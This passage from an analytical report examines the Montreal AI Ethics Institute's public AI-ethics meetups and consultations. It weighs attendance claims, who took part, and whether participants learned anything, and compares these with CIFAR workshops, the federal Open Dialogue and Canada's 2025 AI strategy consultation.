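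A better test of influence would be an unusual proposal, such as the formula for judging risky papers that the institute suggested in its report for Partnership on AI. Each reviewer would score the likelihood of each risk from 0 to 5, multiply each score by a weight for how dangerous the risk was, and add up the results. If the average across reviewers passed a set threshold, the journal could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or publish it under stricter conditions. If Partnership on AI recommended the same formula, that would be good evidence that the institute had influenced it. It wouldn't show that the participants had, because the institute doesn't say who came up with the formula.

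The participants' proposals in Schedule 1 are more useful for this purpose because a Canadian law that gave companies licence points for privacy, or an AI regulator modelled on the one for pesticides, would be easy to recognise. For now, the best testimony that a recipient valued the work is Dilhac's remark about the Declaration, though it concerns the earliest sessions and comes from a friend of the project.

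### Consultation in 2025 and 2026

The institute still takes an interest in how governments consult the public. On 2 September 2025 it published Butalid's article "Beyond Consultation: Building Inclusive AI Governance for Canada's Democratic Future", which appears on its *Resources* page. The article begins with lawmakers and researchers at the Victoria Forum, a conference. In 2020 the institute would probably have held a workshop on the subject first, but by 2025 the regular meetups had long since stopped, so Butalid had no recent meetup to draw on.

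A month after the article, the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to comment on its AI strategy, in what it called a "national sprint". Civil liberties groups, academics and others refused to go along with it. Their open letter, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, calls the government's approach to consultation "deeply misguided and wrongheaded".

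The government received 64,600 responses to 26 questions. It faced the same kind of editing job as Snyder Caron, on a far larger scale, and used four AI models to read the submissions and identify common themes. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) criticised the resulting report for what it left out. Searching for common themes is a poor way to preserve disagreement, whether a machine or a person does it. The institute's submissions had a similar weakness, although it had far fewer comments to handle.

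Some of the sprint's critics set up their own consultation. Citizen Lab's *People’s Consultation on AI Now Accepting Submissions* (2026) announced that the consultation would take submissions until 15 March 2026. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had signed the letter against the sprint. Its director, Ron Deibert, said it was "entirely unacceptable" to let platforms experiment on billions of people for private gain without meaningful restraint. Much as the institute had in 2020, the organisers were collecting the public's views outside the government's own process, and they will face the same choice about how much of each person's view to keep.

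## Whom did the programmes reach, and did they improve public understanding?

Three published figures for the size of the institute's audience measure different things. Gupta wrote in an article on the smart-cities meetup, first published in August 2018, that the series had more than 1,000 "members" from the Montreal community. In March 2019, Akif reported more than 1,400 "participants" since 2017. The institute claims more than 15,000 newsletter subscribers on its About page, which dates from about mid-2025.

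Members had joined the group, probably on Meetup, where people can join with a click and don't have to attend anything. Subscribers had signed up for a newsletter, but they could live anywhere and might never open it. Participants had presumably attended at least one event, but Akif doesn't explain whether someone who came ten times counts once or ten times.

At two meetups a month, Gupta would have held about 40 between the summer of 2017 and March 2019. If the 1,400 are attendances, an average of about 35 people came to each meetup, which is plausible. The same total could come from 35 people who attended every meetup or 1,400 who each attended once. Gupta mentions at least one regular, so on this reading fewer than 1,400 different people attended, perhaps far fewer.

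The 1,400 may be a count of members rather than attendances. The group had 1,000 members in August 2018 and could easily have had 1,400 by the following March, and a magazine writer could have called them participants. If so, nobody knows how many people discussed the readings.

The three figures cannot be added to give the number of people reached, because someone who joined the group, attended one evening and subscribed to the newsletter would be counted three times, and the first and last figures are about seven years apart. The figures also do not measure learning. The subscriber count, for example, treats someone who deletes every issue the same as someone who reads each one closely.

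### The "largest" group in the world

By April 2020 Gupta's biography contained a bolder claim about size. The author note in Gupta and Kapoor's *Comprehensiveness of Archives* (2020), a paper on historical records, credits him with "the largest community driven, public consultation group on AI Ethics in the world". The same claim appears in IVADO's *Abhishek Gupta*, an undated profile from a Montreal AI research consortium, and in CCA's *Abhishek Gupta* (2021), from the Council of Canadian Academies. Speakers and authors usually supply their own biographies, so this is probably one claim that was copied. Nobody appears to have backed it with a head count or a comparison with another group.

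Gupta's figure of 1,400 seems plausible. In the summer of 2020, Mila and Algora Lab, a research group at the Université de Montréal, ran about 50 discussions for UNESCO on the ethics of AI. According to the Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI*, these drew 611 participants from 54 countries. Gupta's figure is higher, but it took nearly two years to reach and may count the same people more than once.

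The UNESCO project was also a temporary exercise run by institutions, so it may not qualify as a "community driven" group. The European AI Alliance, which the European Commission launched in 2018, would not qualify either. *Workshopping AI* (Rasky, 2022) describes it as a way for concerned citizens to comment on AI policy. Without these, there may have been few competitors. The claim could well be true in this narrow sense, but readers have no way to check it.

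### Who came to the meetups

Gupta wrote in 2018 that attendees often had no background in AI or ethics. The institute does not seem to have published a breakdown by occupation, age or education, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Examples include Gupta's high school regular, the teacher who argued with doctoral students, and a young university student in Akif's profile, which adds that such mixed debates weren't rare.

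All the people in these anecdotes were studying or teaching. Writers also tend to choose examples that stand out, so the anecdotes show that non-specialists could join, but not how many did.

The way Gupta organised the evenings probably favoured people who already had an interest in technology. Attendees had to find the group on an events website, and he then asked them to join the discussion on Slack, a chat program used mainly in offices. In his Meetup listing for one working session, he told people to bring a computer as well as pen and paper. Attendees also had to make time for the required reading.

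The venues were mostly universities and company offices in central Montreal, such as the Montreal Neurological Institute on McGill's downtown campus. Anyone who worked or studied nearby could walk over at 6:30 p.m. That hour was harder for parents of young children or people on evening shifts, and most people would not think of going to a software company's office to discuss politics.

Language was probably a barrier as well. Gupta wrote the Meetup listing for the Declaration session on responsibility in English, with no mention of a French session or a French version of the guiding questions. His other listings give no sign of French meetups either. People may have spoken French in their small groups, and he may have organised French sessions that went unrecorded. Still, a French speaker who saw only these listings would reasonably have expected an evening in English.

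Such meetings may have been most needed in French-speaking Quebec. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the report of a federal working group on public awareness, includes a national online survey of 1,222 adults from November 2020. In Quebec, 55.3% of respondents called themselves familiar or somewhat familiar with AI, the lowest share of any region, compared with 81.2% in Ontario. The survey didn't use a random sample, and people in Quebec may simply have been more modest about what they knew.

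### Invited experts and open registration

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs much of the federal AI strategy, recruited participants differently. Between March 2019 and January 2020 it held ten "AI & Society" workshops in eight cities, from Toronto to Honolulu. Teams of researchers proposed the topics, and the workshops drew an average of 25 people. CIFAR called its forums inclusive and diverse.

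Rasky, a doctoral candidate in politics at York University in Toronto, disagreed. The organisers had invited academics, civil servants, activists and various "leaders", often from their own professional networks, and had left out people with no technical knowledge or political power. Rasky argues that this was unfair, because ordinary people suffer most of the harm when AI goes wrong, and also wasteful, because they notice effects that experts miss.

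Rasky worked from CIFAR's published reports and had no lists of attendees, so a few ordinary users may have attended. But the criticism is about whom CIFAR meant to invite, and the reports are good evidence of that. It applies less to the meetups, since anyone could come.

Open registration doesn't guarantee a mixed group of participants, however, as the federal working group found in the spring of 2021. Anyone could register for its "Open Dialogue", a series of online workshops, organised with CIFAR and Algora Lab, in which people discussed imagined uses of AI. Dilhac, who had praised Gupta's work on the Declaration, co-chaired the working group. In Mila's *The dialogue on AI is open!*, he said the goal was to involve more than 1,000 people, in groups of eight to ten.

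The workshops reached 288 adults and 149 secondary school students, 437 people in total. Only about 38% of the 750 registrations for the adult sessions led to someone taking part, so the institute's own registration figures may also overstate attendance. At the same rate, the 73 registrations for its two privacy workshops in February 2020 would have produced about 28 attendances. The real number could have been higher or lower, since the institute's workshops were smaller and took place under different conditions.

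The organisers of the Open Dialogue tried to reach beyond the usual audience. They sent invitations to more than 350 community organisations, advertised on social media, offered sessions in both official languages and wrote a plain-language guide to AI. Even so, 91% of the adults who gave their details had at least one university degree, and only one had neither a degree nor a college diploma. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada collected these details in a voluntary survey that 128 people completed. Graduates may have been more willing to complete it, so the share among all participants could be somewhat lower.

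The working group thought people without prior knowledge felt unqualified and excluded themselves. The guide did not solve this, perhaps because people who feel unqualified never open it. The workshops also took three hours, which was difficult for people with caring duties or without an employer's support. The organisers had no established relationships with many of the communities they wanted to reach, and failed to arrange any of the Indigenous workshops they had planned.

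Gupta had fewer resources than the federal government and asked people to do more reading, so his audience was probably not much less educated than the Open Dialogue's. But the meetups were held in person, so people didn't need a fast internet connection, and each took 90 minutes of an evening, half the length of a federal workshop. They may therefore have drawn some people whom the Open Dialogue missed, though they are unlikely to have drawn a cross-section of Montreal.

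The school sessions came closest to avoiding self-selection, because teachers signed up entire classes and students took part whether or not they cared about AI. The sample was still lopsided, with most sessions in Montreal and three of the six at an all-girls high school. But five of the six were in French, and the organisers reached 149 teenagers through the school sessions, whereas Gupta's article mentions one teenager.

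### Do volunteers need to represent the public?

The case for open meetups is largely practical. Hosts provided the rooms and sometimes the food, so Gupta could hold an evening every two weeks on very little money. Nobody needed an invitation or a qualification, and people could come back as often as they liked. The federal working group eventually made a similar recommendation, that the government fund a toolkit to help communities organise their own workshops on AI. Participants in the Open Dialogue had also asked for more regular discussions to educate people.

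More careful recruitment takes more work than most volunteer organisers could do every fortnight. *WeDesign* (2025) describes a Montreal project on the design of public spaces whose organisers contacted more than 100 community and civic organisations, by email and then by telephone, and ended up with 14 participants. The group was varied, with wheelchair users, elderly people, members of religious and racial minorities, and speakers of both French and English.

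Paying people to take part isn't an easy solution either. When the Scottish Government consulted the public on its AI strategy in 2020, the researchers offered £20 to each individual or £60 to a family, plus technical help by telephone, but their 15 online workshops had 49 participants in total. The pandemic had closed many of the local groups that would have helped with recruitment, so turnout might be higher in an ordinary year.

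The objection to relying on volunteers is that they do not represent the public. This matters little if a meetup is meant to teach, although the enthusiasts who attend are probably the people who least need teaching. The objection is serious when a meetup is used to tell a government what the public thinks. The institute's submission to the Privacy Commissioner attributed the workshop comments to "Montrealers", which was literally true but could suggest that the participants spoke for the city.

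*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes two better ways to choose people for a consultation. Theorists of deliberation favour a random sample, which should roughly reflect the range of views in the population. Participatory designers seek out the people a system will affect, especially those whom others tend to ignore. In a consultation on privacy, the first method might have produced a panel of randomly chosen residents, and the second a group of people who had been refused loans by an automated system. The institute seems to have used neither method, so its workshops were best at producing ideas and objections, which can be good whoever thinks of them.

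Even in a varied group, some people argue more effectively than others. Rasky warns that public forums favour clear arguments backed by scientific evidence, which puts people who speak from personal experience at a disadvantage. Gupta's small groups gave everyone time to talk, but a teacher among three doctoral students might still have deferred to them. Rasky suggests giving ordinary participants special powers, such as the right to make the final changes to a report, whereas the institute's staff decided the final wording of its submissions.

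### Did people learn anything?

In 2019 Gupta told Akif that participants were taking ideas back to their workplaces and communities, "enhancing public competence at a larger level". This implies both that people learned at the meetups and that they passed on what they learned. The institute does not appear to have published a participant survey or before-and-after test that would support either claim.

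The institute did have a chance to collect some evidence. Gupta scheduled the last five minutes of the Declaration session on responsibility for "wrap-up and feedback". Any notes he kept could still be useful, but feedback given at the end of an event usually shows how much people enjoyed it rather than what they learned.

The learning community left more evidence because it produced a report. The chapters show what members could write by the end, but not how much of that they learned in the seminars, because several were already AI professionals and nobody published a record of what members knew at the start.

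Gupta could have measured participants' understanding better without much difficulty. In the national survey of November 2020, respondents judged whether AI could perform each of 11 tasks and were right about seven on average. They also identified which of six common technologies used AI, averaging 4.2 correct answers. Gupta could have asked participants simple questions like these before they received the readings and again after the meetup. To find out whether the discussion itself helped, he would also have needed a comparison group that did the reading but didn't attend.

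Asking people whether they feel better informed is a poor substitute for testing their understanding. About 71% of the survey's respondents considered themselves at least somewhat familiar with AI, while Deloitte found in 2019 that only 4% of Canadians were confident they could explain what AI was and how it worked. The results may both be right, since the questions differed, but the gap shows how much measured "literacy" depends on the wording.

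A quiz about AI's abilities also goes out of date. In 2020 the survey's designers marked it correct to say that AI was poor at identifying human bias, but an answer like that may not stay correct. Gupta's "public competence" is more durable but harder to test. An evaluator might ask participants to criticise an unfamiliar proposal before and after a series of meetups, then give the answers to a marker who doesn't know which were written first.

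Even the Open Dialogue, with government money and university partners, mainly asked participants for their opinions. After the discussions, 74% of those surveyed thought the social benefits of AI were significant, and 42% thought they outweighed the harms. These answers don't show whether people understood AI any better, because someone can become more optimistic either by learning about AI or by hearing an optimist talk about it.

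Some workshop organisers teach the basics during the session. The facilitator in *When no one shows up (at first)* (2025) began with a ten-minute presentation on AI hype, algorithmic bias and related problems, including a "Question Zero" about whether a situation calls for an AI system at all. This approach teaches everyone the same basics, including those who had no time to read, and it would make a test easier to design because the organisers know what they taught. A ten-minute presentation covers less than five or six articles, but people who skipped Gupta's readings got only a five-minute introduction.

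Gupta's second claim, that learning spread from participants to their communities, is more doubtful. The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly, which Rasky offers as a model for a forum on AI, brought together 160 randomly chosen residents in 2004. They spent most of a year studying electoral systems and travelled around the province to hear from other residents. Their proposed voting system failed in a referendum. Rasky blames the provincial government for not explaining the proposal, citing studies of the vote in which residents who knew more about it were more likely to support it. If months of well-publicised work by 160 people left much of the province uninformed, a 90-minute meetup probably had little effect beyond the friends and colleagues of those who came.

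The institute's partnerships manager, Wright, later recognised the problem of measurement, at least for companies. In *Engaging the Public in AI's Journey* (2023), a column on a conference in London, Wright wrote that businesses would need metrics to show the impact of public engagement, and that how to develop them "remains to be seen". Wright also wrote that public engagement had no templates or core examples to follow. Five years earlier, Gupta's article on the smart-cities evening had explained to other organisers how to run a meetup, but he had no results showing that people learned from one.
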